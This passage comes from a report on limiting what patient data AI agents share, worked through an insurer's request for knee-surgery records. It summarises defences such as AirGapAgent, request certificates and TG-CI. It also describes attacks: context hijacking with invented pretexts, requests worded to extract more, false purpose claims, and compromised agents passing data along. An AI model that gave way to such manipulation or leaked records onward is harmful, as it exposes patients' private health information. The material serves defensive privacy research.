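By default, these rules allow any call that no rule forbids, so a call to a tool that nobody thought of goes through. A hospital answering insurers could instead refuse everything except the items on its protocol for the operation. It would probably get more complaints about missing records, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too restrictive.

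*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that simple fixed rules could enforce many requirements without making agents less useful, but that other requirements still needed a model's judgement.

### A permission for one request

Scopes and policies usually say what an agent may do in general. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a narrower permission for each request. A server reads the user's message and issues a short-lived certificate that lists the actions and records the message calls for. It hides tools that the request doesn't need, then checks every call against the certificate. The certificate can only reduce the agent's existing access:

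access for this request ⊆ agent's general access

Suppose a user asks for a summary of this month's records. The certificate allows reading and summarising but not bulk export, even if the agent is allowed to export records for other tasks. Text in an attachment can't add permissions to the certificate, because the server derives it only from the user's message.

Zhu and Wang first tested the checks with certificates they had written themselves. Of their 176 invented tasks, 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. The system showed the agent an unjustified high-risk tool or accepted an improper action in all 74 of these without certificates, and in none with them.

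The results were much worse when language models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. Three open-weight models ran 306 trials:

- In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, meaning proposed actions that still awaited approval. It carried out none of them.
- In 108 trials with legitimate requests, it completed no task outright. Another 36 produced a draft for a person to review, and 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call.

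The models' main weakness was writing exact limits. In a separate test, they identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of tasks but the exact limits on records in only 18% to 58%. Rescoring the earlier trials with a stricter check on those limits, Zhu and Wang eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15. Stronger models would probably make fewer formatting errors and write better certificates, but the study didn't test any.

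In the knee case, an insurer could use a certificate to stop its own agent from sending an over-broad request. The instruction "Decide whether to approve this operation" would have to become a list of permitted records, which is the step that the models found hardest. The method only keeps an agent within its user's request, so if an employee typed "Get the complete chart", an accurate certificate would permit it. As with CaMeL, a hospital should therefore work from its own standing instructions, not from the insurer's message.

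### From 200 entries to 30

Suppose the hospital's rules for knee authorisations let its agent retrieve only orders, consultation notes, imaging reports, therapy summaries, and records of procedures and medicines, all from the past 12 months.

| Limits applied | Entries left | Needed entries among them | Excess disclosure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 8 | 192/200 = 96% | 0% |
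| Record type | 90 | 8 | 82/90 = 91% | 0% |
| Record type and date | 30 | 8 | 22/30 = 73% | 0% |

The two limits keep 170 entries from the agent. The 22 unneeded entries that remain have the right type and date but the wrong subject. They might include a chest X-ray, a dermatologist's note, three psychiatric consultation notes and a pelvic ultrasound. If the hospital has labelled the psychiatric and reproductive health entries, another rule can remove the three psychiatric notes and the ultrasound. That leaves 26 entries, of which 18 are unneeded, so the excess disclosure is 69%.

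A rule that filters by body-part code could also remove the chest X-ray. It would help less with consultation notes, because the hospital may code a note only as "consultation" and mention a knee or a rash only in the text. A fixed rule also has to accept or reject a whole note, including any irrelevant details.

Tighter limits can also cause a shortfall. If the patient had the steroid injection eight months ago, a six-month limit would exclude it and the shortfall would be 1/8, or 12.5%. The hospital could let the insurer's agent ask for a named older item and give a reason, but a person or a model would then have to decide whether the reason was good enough.

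### Why a false purpose passes

Byun and colleagues describe three ways for a database to establish why someone wants data. The requester can state the purpose, the organisation can register each program for a purpose, or the system can infer the purpose from circumstances such as the employee's job and the time of day. Their system used the first method, which they admit "requires complete trust on the users".

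The other two methods can catch some false claims. If the hospital registers the insurer's agent for payment only, its code can reject a request from that agent marked "treatment". *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) extends the third method by checking the purpose against the requester's attributes and the context of the request.

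These checks work best inside one organisation, because it knows its employees' jobs. A hospital knows much less about another organisation's agent, so it would probably still miss a false treatment claim like GuardDog's.

The Cedar rule for "patient care" would reject the insurer's request if it honestly gave "payment" as its purpose, but accept a request that falsely gave "patient care", because the code only compares the words.

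A false purpose can also let a requester avoid other limits. If the hospital applies its limits on type and date only to payment requests, a clinic that falsely claims treatment is not subject to them and may receive all 200 entries. Limits that apply whatever the stated purpose, such as one patient per request or a maximum number of charts per day, would still stop a company from collecting thousands of charts at once, but they would not stop it from taking this patient's chart.

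## Can a language model judge which data a request needs?

The fixed rules left 30 entries that the hospital's agent could send, and only 8 of them are relevant to the knee operation. Telling a consultation about the knee from one about a rash requires reading the notes, which a language model can do. The hospital could have a separate model read the task and the 30 entries and pass on only what the task needs. In tests since 2024, such models have removed most of the unneeded data, but they have also dropped needed items. One filter leaked over four times as often when the request pressed for more detail.

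Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) call the underlying difficulty the "semantic boundary problem" in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. Someone states a task in ordinary language, and the system has to work out what data the task requires.

### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, introduced the approach for personal assistants that hold a user's private details. They wanted to stop an attack they call context hijacking, in which the other party invents circumstances that would justify a disclosure. In their example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other side announces an alien invasion and asks for the user's age to help save the Earth. Less outlandish excuses worked too. An ordinary agent is vulnerable because it reads the question while holding all of the user's data. AirGapAgent splits the work between two models:

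1. The minimiser reads the user's task and the user's data, and selects the items that the task needs. It never sees the other party's questions.
2. A second model talks to the other party, but holds only the selected items.

If the other party asks for something outside the selection, the agent can ask the user whether to share it.

The researchers tested this with invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a table or a vaccination. These figures are now history, because the models date from 2023 and 2024:

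| Model and design | Needed items shared, plain question | Unneeded items withheld, plain question | Unneeded items withheld, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, ordinary agent | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, ordinary agent | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The attack could still extract whatever the minimiser had wrongly let through, which explains the drop for GPT-4. With Gemini Ultra, the protection reduced the number of needed items that were shared. Gemini Ultra had generated the labels for what was appropriate to share, which probably inflated its own results.

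The minimiser relied heavily on a precise description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues described only the task's general area, the share of unneeded items withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. "Payment" is a similarly vague description of the knee request. Yi (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, reports that clearing up ambiguities raised the precision of models' sharing decisions by up to 13.3% and their recall by up to 22.3%.

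AirGapAgent also assumes that the task comes from a trusted user. In the knee case, the insurer sends the request, so the hospital should write the task itself, as with CaMeL.

A minimiser that judges most items correctly can still release a lot of unneeded data when most of a chart is irrelevant. Suppose it matched Gemini Ultra's results under attack, where the model withheld 96.7% of unneeded items and shared 87.3% of needed ones. Given all 200 entries, it would release about 6 of the 192 unneeded ones and 7 of the 8 needed ones, so excess disclosure would be about 48%. Given only the 30 entries that pass the fixed rules, it would release fewer than one unneeded entry on average, and excess disclosure would be about 9%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the unneeded entries among the 30 look more like the needed ones, but the difference is still a good reason to apply the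 fixed rules first.

### Finding the minimum by trial

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how little a model needs. GPT-4o marked the personal details in a prompt, such as names, places and dates. For each detail, the software could delete it, replace it with a general description or keep it. The goal was to

maximise privacy, subject to: quality of the answer ≥ a set minimum

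The search began with the most heavily censored version of the prompt and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. For exam questions, "good enough" meant five correct answers in a row.

On everyday prompts, GPT-5 could work with 85.7% of the details deleted and another 8.6% generalised. On medical and legal exam questions, it could do without 97.1% of the details. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% of the details in everyday prompts. The data a request needs therefore depends partly on the recipient's model, and an insurer could end up with a claim to more of a patient's chart by using a worse model.

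The software deleted personal details rather than clinical findings, and the researchers kept only exam questions that all nine models could reliably answer, so these figures don't show that 97% of a medical chart is irrelevant.

The models were much worse at predicting the minimum without a search. Most predictions kept more information than GPT-5 needed, and nearly all did on the medical questions. Models often replaced a detail with a general description when deleting it would have worked. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may not know what information they need to solve a task.

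A hospital couldn't run this search on a live request, because the search compares each answer with a known correct answer or with the answer to the full prompt. Using the full prompt would already have given the insurer's model all the data. The search would be more useful on past cases, when an insurer is drawing up its list of evidence.

### Training a model to choose

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to reason about which details fit the context before writing a message. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the details. Each of about 700 invented examples had some details that the task required and others that the model should withhold. Provided the response was in the right format, the model received

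reward = required details included ÷ all required details − restricted details included ÷ all restricted details

Sending everything and sending nothing both earn zero. After training, Qwen2.5-7B left out every restricted detail in 75.0% of test cases, up from 46.9%. It left out every restricted detail and included every required one in 48.4% of cases, up from 29.7%, so it still made at least one mistake in more than half. Mistral-7B improved more on this combined measure, from 24.5% to 73.4%. Both models are small and the test set had only 73 examples, but Lan and colleagues found that the improvements carried over to a benchmark with human annotations.

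The reward also contains a judgement about harm. With 8 needed entries and 22 unneeded ones, omitting a needed entry lowers the reward by 1/8 and releasing an unneeded one lowers it by 1/22. The model would learn to treat a missing steroid record as nearly three times as bad as a leaked psychiatric note. Lan shows that changing the weights shifts the balance between the two errors, so whoever trains the model decides how serious each is relative to the other.

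Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, make the rule easier to inspect. MINIM is a filter that runs on the user's own device and decides which parts of a screen to send to an agent elsewhere. A small trained model gives every item two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. Ordinary code then acts on the scores:

- If necessity is below 1, remove the item.
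- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, replace the sensitive value with a placeholder.
- Otherwise, keep the item.

In 662 tests with web pages, the filter kept 94.9% of the items critical to the task. Leakage, which weights each unneeded item by its sensitivity and length, was 10.1% of what sending the full page would have leaked. General-purpose models prompted with the scoring instructions kept slightly more critical items but leaked 19% to 31%. The larger Llama 3.3 70B leaked more than the 8B version.

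The 94.9% includes items whose values the filter had masked. A masked item may be enough for an agent that has to find a password field, but an insurer can't use an injection record with the date and drug blanked out. Yu and colleagues also assumed that the recipient follows the protocol and doesn't try to manipulate the filter. Nobody has tested MINIM on medical charts.

### The smallest sufficient part of a record

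A chart is easier to trim when its contents are separate facts instead of pages of text. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, treat a record as a graph, in which typed links connect items, such as "patient, prescribed, warfarin". They define minimisation as choosing a part S of the record G that solves

minimise |S|, subject to:

- S ⊆ G
- permit(r, p, x) for every x in S
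- sufficient(S, Q)

The system must find the smallest part of the record (S) that is enough to answer the request (Q) and contains only items that the requester's relationship to the patient (r) and purpose (p) permit. Ordinary code can check whether each item is permitted, because that is an access rule. It is harder to judge whether S is enough to answer the request. A planner, which may be a language model, first turns the request into a list of information needs, and the system then checks whether S covers the list.

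Khanzadeh and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A cardiologist asks whether a patient's medicines might interact. The access rules remove a diagnosis of depression, a psychiatric note and a bill. The system then finds the prescriptions, their doses and a penicillin allergy, but drops the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation because it matches nothing on the list. That diagnosis is the reason for one of the prescriptions and affects how a cardiologist thinks about blood thinners, so the answer covers the request as written but may be clinically inadequate.

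They therefore distinguish four kinds of sufficiency:

- structural, meaning that the selection covers every listed need;
- task, meaning that the recipient can do the job;
- clinical or legal, meaning that it also meets professional standards;
- answer, meaning that a model would respond much as it would with all the permitted data.

Their design guarantees only the structural kind, and they present no working system or experiments. A malicious request could steer the planner towards too long a list. They call this a live risk but leave it out of scope. An agreed list for knee operations would remove the planner from routine cases.

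### Yes-or-no answers, ranges and categories

A hospital can also answer a question without sending the underlying entry. If the insurer needs to know whether the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy, "yes" may be enough. The hospital's agent could say that the patient had a steroid injection within the past year without giving the date. It could confirm that the patient took an anti-inflammatory drug for three months without sending the medication list, which also names an antidepressant. Excess disclosure and shortfall count whole entries, so neither measure reflects the reduction in what is disclosed.

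Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, tested what vaguer answers cost and save. Seven models drafted replies for users with something to hide, such as a job interview behind a request for time off, in 792 scenarios. A simulated recipient then asked two natural follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the secret. An exact guess counted as 1 and a guess of the right category as 0.5. Usefulness was scored from 0.2 to 1. The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven models:

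| What the agent did with the private detail | Leakage | Usefulness | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it freely | 0.29 | 0.95 | 6.2 points |
| Left it out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 8.3 points |
| Gave a general category | 0.24 | 0.81 | 11.8 points |
| Substituted a false detail | 0.22 | 0.94 | 3.9 points |

General categories did poorly, partly because the scoring gives the guesser half a point when a reply openly names the category. But exact guesses also rose most after follow-up questions. A vague reply narrows the possibilities and invites another question, and the models' later answers tended to move closer to the truth.

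False details gave the best balance, but a hospital can't use them, because an insurer would be deciding on invented evidence and a false entry in a medical record could harm the patient later. The hospital would have to omit or generalise details instead.

The hospital can avoid some of the trouble with follow-up questions by answering fixed questions in a fixed format and refusing to elaborate, although Xiao and colleagues didn't test this. But a bare "yes" gives the insurer nothing to check, so the insurer may not notice if a model misreads the chart. Short answers are safest for facts that the hospital stores as codes, such as attendance at physiotherapy, because ordinary software can look them up. The hospital should send the X-ray report itself, because its details decide the case.

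### Requests worded to obtain more

In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) tested deliberate attempts to extract secrets, which Xiao and colleagues' scenarios did not include. Cai and colleagues gave an agent 149 email tasks, each in an ordinary version and a strategic version that kept the legitimate task but added demands for exact values, raw records, source evidence or "all relevant details".

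The simplest defence was PrivacyChecker, which Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes as a lightweight module that makes agents more sensitive to context. It reviewed each draft and sent bad ones back for repair. Cai and colleagues added a small local model that first rewrote the draft under a "release contract", a structured list of what to preserve, what to generalise and what not to add. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final email leaked at least one sensitive item:

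| Defence | Ordinary request | Strategic request |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 11.4% | 28.2% |
| Local rewriter alone | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| Rewriter, then checker | 4.0% | 18.8% |

The combination leaked least in both conditions and also produced more usable ordinary emails, 92.6% against 85.2% for the checker alone. But nearly one in five strategic requests still led to a leak. When the rewriter worked on saved drafts from strategic requests, the full contract reduced leaks to 14.8%, compared with 32.2% for a general instruction to protect privacy.

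A determined requester could probably get more data than these figures suggest. Cai and colleagues used two fixed versions of each task, so nobody rephrased a request after a refusal. A model from the same family as the checker judged the leaks. Their system wrote the contract from the instruction and the draft, so manipulative wording could influence the contract itself. A minimiser like AirGapAgent's, which never sees the wording, might resist manipulation better, but no study has compared the two on the same requests.

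A requester may get more data just by repeating the same request. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-5's privacy violations reached 25.1% when researchers ran the same prompts five times, because it leaked different details each time. Prompts that stressed privacy made models share everything or nothing. To prevent repeated requests from revealing more, a hospital should save the filter's first decision and return the same entries if the insurer's agent asks again.

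### From 30 entries to 9

Suppose the hospital's model reads the 30 entries and releases 9, of which 7 are needed. Excess disclosure is 2/9, or 22%, down from 73% with the fixed rules alone. The shortfall rises from zero to 1/8, or 12.5%, because the model withholds one of the 8 needed entries.

The two unneeded entries are a chest X-ray and a psychiatric note. The model selected the note because it mentions that knee pain keeps the patient awake. The missing entry is the steroid injection, which the hospital recorded under the drug's name without mentioning the knee. A rule against releasing labelled psychiatric notes would have kept the note out, and a written list that explicitly includes injections might have prevented the omission.

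The hospital can also change how sure the model must be before it releases an entry. The results might look like this:

| Threshold for release | Entries released | Needed entries among them | Excess disclosure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 8 | 6/14 = 43% | 0/8 = 0% |
| Medium | 9 | 7 | 2/9 = 22% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 0/5 = 0% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

None of the three is best in general, because the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

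### Which error does more harm?

When an insurer requests records, a missing entry can delay the operation or lead to a refusal. That is serious for someone in pain, but the insurer can ask for the injection record and the hospital can send it the same day. Nobody can reliably take back a psychiatric note once the insurer's systems have copied it. This favours a fairly high threshold for sharing an entry, provided that the insurer's agent reports what is missing instead of refusing the claim.

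For treatment, the balance usually favours disclosure, because an anaesthetist who never learns of a patient's addiction treatment can't ask about it. Khanzadeh and colleagues warn about this kind of omission. A hospital that uses a model to trim charts for clinicians should therefore at least tell them when something has been withheld and let them ask for it.

The threshold could also vary with the entry, if the hospital weighed the two errors as Zhang and colleagues did for agents fetching data. If leaking a psychiatric note is four times as bad as omitting a needed item, the note should be shared only when the model gives at least an 80% probability that the request needs it. If leaking a chest X-ray is a ninth as bad as an omission, 10% would be enough. The calculation is simple, but hospitals lack the reliable probabilities and agreed weights for each kind of harm that it requires.

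### Who decides what is necessary?

People disagree about these harms. Zhou and colleagues asked five people which of two versions of a prompt was more private, and in over half of the cases fewer than 80% agreed. Judgements of necessity can be just as debatable. In AirGapAgent's test data, the labelling model marked holiday preferences as something a job applicant's agent could share, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when it schedules shifts. The reason is plausible, but many applicants would still object. A model trained on such labels learns to apply the same judgement to everyone, including people who disagree with it.

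Everyone who might set the threshold has a stake in where it is set. The insurer knows its coverage policy best, but loses nothing when it receives too much data. The hospital hears more complaints about missing entries than about unneeded ones. The company that sells the filter may also consider its own costs. Cai and colleagues propose a formula for choosing a defence that weighs privacy against usefulness and computing expenses, with the platform making the choice. Patients are harmed when either too much or too little data is sent, but few of them know what a knee authorisation requires.

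Kochar and colleagues want minimisation to be based on the task a user has authorised, because companies tend to define their purposes broadly. In the knee case, it isn't obvious who the user is, since the patient, the surgeon and the insurer's reviewer are all involved in the request. But all three could accept "decide whether to approve this operation" as the task.

Dividing the decision among several parties is easier than giving it to one. The insurer should have to publish the evidence it needs for each operation, and clinicians should be able to challenge the list. Patients can say which kinds of entry they consider most sensitive. The hospital can then set the threshold, test it on past cases and send the doubtful entries to a member of staff. If each request has 30 candidate entries instead of 200, and the model classifies most of them with high confidence, that person might have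 three or four to read per request.

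## Can limits on use follow a record from agent to agent?

Even if a hospital sends only the eight entries needed for the knee decision, the insurer's agent can copy the X-ray report to other agents, and no filter at the hospital can stop it. Researchers have built controls that follow an item along a chain of agents, and in tests these stopped most improper transfers. But the tests assumed that one system handles every message, and no such system covers both a hospital and an insurer.

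### Three ways data reaches the wrong agent

Suppose the insurer also runs a marketing agent, which chooses customers for offers of knee braces and gym memberships. The patient has never agreed to marketing. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, distinguish three kinds of improper disclosure, any of which could happen here:

- Direct disclosure means that a transfer is improper in itself. The hospital releases a psychiatric note by mistake, and the insurer's agent sends it to the marketing agent.
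- Cumulative disclosure means that harmless items together reveal a secret. The insurer's agent tells the marketing agent not to phone on Tuesday mornings, when the patient has a regular appointment. Later it forwards the address from the patient's travel claims for those mornings, which is the address of an addiction clinic.
- Transitive disclosure means that a permitted recipient passes data on to someone who shouldn't have it. The hospital properly sends the X-ray report to the insurer's agent, which forwards it to the marketing agent.

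Every transitive disclosure includes an improper transfer, but checking the hospital's own release does not reveal it, because the insurer does need the X-ray report. Wu and colleagues classify AirGapAgent and MINIM, which select the data a task needs, as protecting only against direct disclosure.

### Judging the whole route before release

Wu and colleagues propose Task-Graph Contextual Integrity (TG-CI), which applies contextual integrity to an item's whole planned route. It works in five steps:

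1. The system draws a task graph, in which points stand for agents and arrows for the transfers that the task calls for. Each agent has a subtask, and each arrow has a rule about the conditions of the transfer. Two agents that could message each other have no arrow between them unless the task needs one.
2. It keeps a disclosure history for each agent, listing what that agent has already received.
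3. For each item, it works out the propagation scope, meaning the agents that the item may reach and the arrows it would follow.
4. A language model judges every transfer in that scope against written norms, using the five parameters of contextual integrity and the recipient's history.
5. The system approves the scope only if every transfer in it passes.

In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

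TG-CI(d, a, P) = ⋀ CI(d, u, v, a, ρ | D(v)), taken over every transfer u → v in P

Here d is the patient, a is the type of data and P is the propagation scope. For each transfer, u is the sender, v is the recipient, ρ is the transmission principle and D(v) is what the recipient already holds. Each CI term is 1 if the transfer is proper and 0 if it isn't. The symbol ⋀ means "and", so a single 0 makes the result 0.

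Suppose the insurer's side is a chain of three agents. An intake agent receives the hospital's documents and passes them to a review agent, which decides on the operation and sends a case summary to the marketing agent. For the X-ray report, the calculation is:

| Transfer | Is it proper? | CI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent → intake agent | Yes, the insurer needs the report | 1 |
| Intake agent → review agent | Yes, the review agent makes the decision | 1 |
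| Review agent → marketing agent | No, marketing is a different purpose | 0 |

The result is 1 ∧ 1 ∧ 0 = 0, so the full route is inadmissible.

The judge's decision about the addiction clinic's address should depend on the history. The judge might allow the address if the marketing agent has no other information about the patient's week, but should return 0 if the agent already has the Tuesday appointments, because the two together reveal the secret.

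Full-Scope Mode, one of TG-CI's two responses to an inadmissible route, blocks the item before it enters the chain. In the knee case, none of the eight entries is allowed to reach the marketing agent, so the insurer would receive nothing, a shortfall of 100%.

Auto-Region Mode releases the item but blocks the first improper transfer between agents. The intake and review agents would get the X-ray report, and a gate would remove it from anything the review agent sent to marketing. The gate compares each sentence of a message with the prohibited item, first by exact wording and then by meaning, using small language models. It deletes matching sentences, or blocks the whole message if it can't separate them safely.

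The insurer would do better to leave the marketing agent out of the graph, since a decision about a knee operation doesn't need one. The calculation then becomes 1 ∧ 1 = 1, and even Full-Scope Mode releases the report. The gate also blocks any message that has no planned arrow in the graph, so the review agent couldn't send marketing a summary. Whoever draws the graph therefore has a lot of influence over which agents receive the report or a summary of it.

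### The test on 144 cases

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, MAPLE-Bench, with 36 cases in each of four areas: health care, finance, human resources and everyday life. Each case has four agents and 30 invented items of information, of which only seven help to answer the task's five multiple-choice questions. One or two of the agents are compromised and may ask for too much or misstate what they need. These are the averages for the main configuration, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transfers:

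| Protection | What it judges | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Local-History | The first release from memory, given the recipient's history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Online Atomic | Every transfer, as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| TG-CI, Auto-Region | The planned route, stopping at the first improper arrow | 1.49 | 80.0% |
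| TG-CI, Full-Scope | The planned route, all or nothing | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Compared with Local-History, TG-CI reduced unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% in Auto-Region Mode and 94.1% in Full-Scope Mode, while keeping 96.1% and 93.6% of Local-History's accuracy. Local-History is a rather weak baseline, though, because it doesn't check what agents pass on after the first release. Compared with Online Atomic, which does check this, TG-CI reduced unauthorised disclosures by 76% and 90%.

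Most of the disclosures that Online Atomic missed were transitive. A likely reason is that TG-CI evaluates each item in its original form, while a check on live messages has to recognise the item after agents have reworded it and mixed it with other facts.

How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, accuracy fell from 81.0% without protection to 68.4% in Auto-Region Mode and 62.2% in Full-Scope Mode. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the drop in scores understates how much useful information the filters removed. The judging also takes a lot of computation, averaging between 133,000 and 145,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per case. Full-Scope Mode used more than Auto-Region Mode because agents that received nothing asked again.

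TG-CI requires the task graph to stay fixed while the agents work, so an insurer's agent that found the MRI report unreadable couldn't bring in an imaging specialist's agent halfway through. It also requires all messages and memory requests to pass through a channel that the system monitors. Wu and colleagues exclude private side channels and codes hidden in permitted messages. They supplied the norms for each case themselves, and say that experts and the people affected would need to help write the norms for real deployments.

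### How the layout of agents affects who sees the data

TG-CI worked about equally well whether agents formed a chain, a tree or a branching network. Without such protection, the layout matters more. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak benchmark in six layouts. They started with two agents and then added others that had no permission to see the protected data. The figures show how often protected data reached at least one added agent, with the ranges covering runs with and without attacks:

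| Layout | Number of agents | Scenarios in which data reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| A coordinator and six workers | 7 | 34.4–38.6% |
| Equals that can all message one another | 4, 7 or 10 | 43.1–47.8% |
| A hierarchy with two middle managers | 7 | 49.9–52.2% |

The 0% for the two-agent layout is true by definition, because that layout has no added agents. It doesn't mean that two agents are safe, since between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios in every layout had an unauthorised disclosure somewhere. Adding agents affected how far the data travelled but hardly changed how often it leaked.

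No layout was consistently the worst. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, and the hierarchy was not clearly the worst with the three other models that Ogundoyin and Ikram tried. In the larger layouts without attacks, data reached an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The software that connects the agents affected leakage even more. With the same model and scenarios, leakage ranged from 0.29% of the events checked in Google's framework to 43.38% in AutoGen. In the hierarchy, when data had to pass through another agent to reach an added one, AutoGen leaked in 2.8% of runs and LangGraph in 60.3%, probably because LangGraph's agents share a common store of information, so a fact can spread without an agent repeating it. An insurer that changed its framework could therefore change who sees the X-ray report without changing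 any privacy rule.

When one agent asked another to confirm or restate a particular value, the second agent disclosed protected data 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of exchange. For example, a marketing agent that asked "Is this customer waiting for a knee operation?" might learn more than one that made a general request.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for cumulative disclosure in 179,098 single messages, pairs of channels and pairs of agents' views, none of which stated the secret. They found no confirmed case in which anyone could work it out. This suggests that agents mostly leak by repeating facts, and that cumulative disclosure is less common in ordinary work than in MAPLE-Bench, where every case contains combinations designed to reveal something. The addiction clinic case is still possible, because anyone can look up an address. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite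 earlier work in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents to infer facts that none had stated.

### Filtering by recipient

An ordinary privacy filter checks whether a value is sensitive. Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, a filter that also checks who is about to receive it. RECONS first detects protected values in a message, then determines whether the recipient may have each one. Finally, it transforms those the recipient may not have. Depending on the value, this means encrypting it, substituting a consistent false name, rewriting the sentence or deleting the value. The review agent would receive the X-ray report unchanged, while the marketing agent would get a message without it.

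They tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it:

| Filter | Prohibited values that still got through | Permitted values that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes every sensitive value it detects | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with one list of permitted fields for all recipients | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS leaked about as much as blanket deletion but kept far more of what recipients were allowed to see (94.1% versus 20.5%). However, only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained anything a recipient was allowed to see, so this difference is less certain than it looks.

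The last row fits the theory poorly, because a simple list of permitted fields, applied to every recipient alike, did nearly as well on leaks and better on permitted data. The benefit of checking recipients was clearer in the development data, where the simple list let through 50 of 2,092 prohibited values because they were in permitted fields but going to the wrong agent. The recipient check caught all 50. A test with more data that one agent may see and another may not, such as the knee patient's X-ray report, would be more informative.

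Detection is the bigger problem, since RECONS had not detected 95.5% of the values that got through. It missed facts in ordinary prose most often. It let through 55.7% of values whose sensitivity depends on context, such as diagnoses, compared with 23.3% of values with a fixed format, such as account numbers. Much of a medical chart is prose, so a hospital or insurer can expect a rate closer to 55.7%.

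Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried withholding a value from a permitted agent if any path led from that agent to a prohibited one. This blocked 14 of 17 permitted values, often because of paths the data would never have taken. TG-CI's Full-Scope Mode also risks needless refusals, but it should produce fewer because its graph contains only planned transfers.

### Separate organisations

Both designs need an operator that can see the agents and their messages. The insurer could be that operator for its own agents and install TG-CI between its review and marketing agents. The hospital couldn't, because A2A hides the insurer's agents from it.

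The hospital also knows what it has sent the insurer, but not what the insurer has received from pharmacies, other hospitals and the patient's travel claims. Only the insurer can tell that an address, combined with those other records, would reveal a secret.

The hospital could ask the insurer to declare its task graph before each release, listing every agent that will receive the X-ray report and why. This would turn a vague "payment" request into a specific commitment. But the hospital could not check whether the list was complete, and an insurer that wanted the data for marketing would leave its marketing agent off. Even an honest insurer might not have a full list. According to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026), one health system found that the number of agents built with its approved low-code tools was about three times the number of uses that had passed formal review.

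### Labels that travel with the record

If the hospital can't watch the data, it can attach instructions to it. Data Segmentation for Privacy (DS4P) is HL7's method for attaching security labels to health records. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* (2023) explains how to put them on any FHIR resource, or on part of one. The guide was still at the trial-use stage in that version. A label for the knee X-ray report might contain:

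| Part of the label | What it states | For the X-ray report |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | One of six levels of protection | Normal |
| Governing policy | The law or policy behind the label | HIPAA |
| Purpose of use | What the recipient may use the data for | Payment |
| Obligations | What the recipient must do | Disclose only the minimum necessary |
| Refrains | What the recipient must not do | Don't redisclose without the patient's consent |

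Only the confidentiality level is compulsory, and it can depend on the law as well as the data. HL7 notes that information about HIV is rated "normal" under HIPAA but "restricted" under some state laws.

The refrain in the table might not keep the report from the marketing agent. If both agents belong to the insurer, HIPAA treats the transfer as a use within one organisation, not a disclosure to another, so the purpose tag would have to stop it. "Payment" excludes marketing, but it's as broad in a label as in a request, and would let the insurer reuse the report for other payment decisions. HL7 acknowledges that purpose labels can't fully express which activities a policy permits, and plans to add ways of describing whole workflows.

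Someone also has to choose the right label. HL7 points out that a record can be sensitive by inference, for example when it shows an appointment at a clinic known for treating addiction. Labelling software therefore has to examine a record's links to other records as well as its text. *FHIR Granular Sensitive Data Segmentation* (2025) describes a pilot of open-source labelling software on real patients' records rather than invented data, focused on information about substance use. The pilot doesn't show whether labels stay attached as a record passes through a chain of agents.

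Labels are easy to lose. Jafari (2023) told a federal task force that health data moves in several formats and through several gateways, so every exchange has to enforce the labels. At the time, no specification harmonised labels across HL7's older formats and FHIR. Agents can also lose labels when they summarise records. If the review agent writes a two-line summary of the X-ray report, the summary is new text with no label unless software adds one. A cautious system would give the summary the strictest label of anything the agent had read, much as FIDES does inside one system.

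### Instructions for agents

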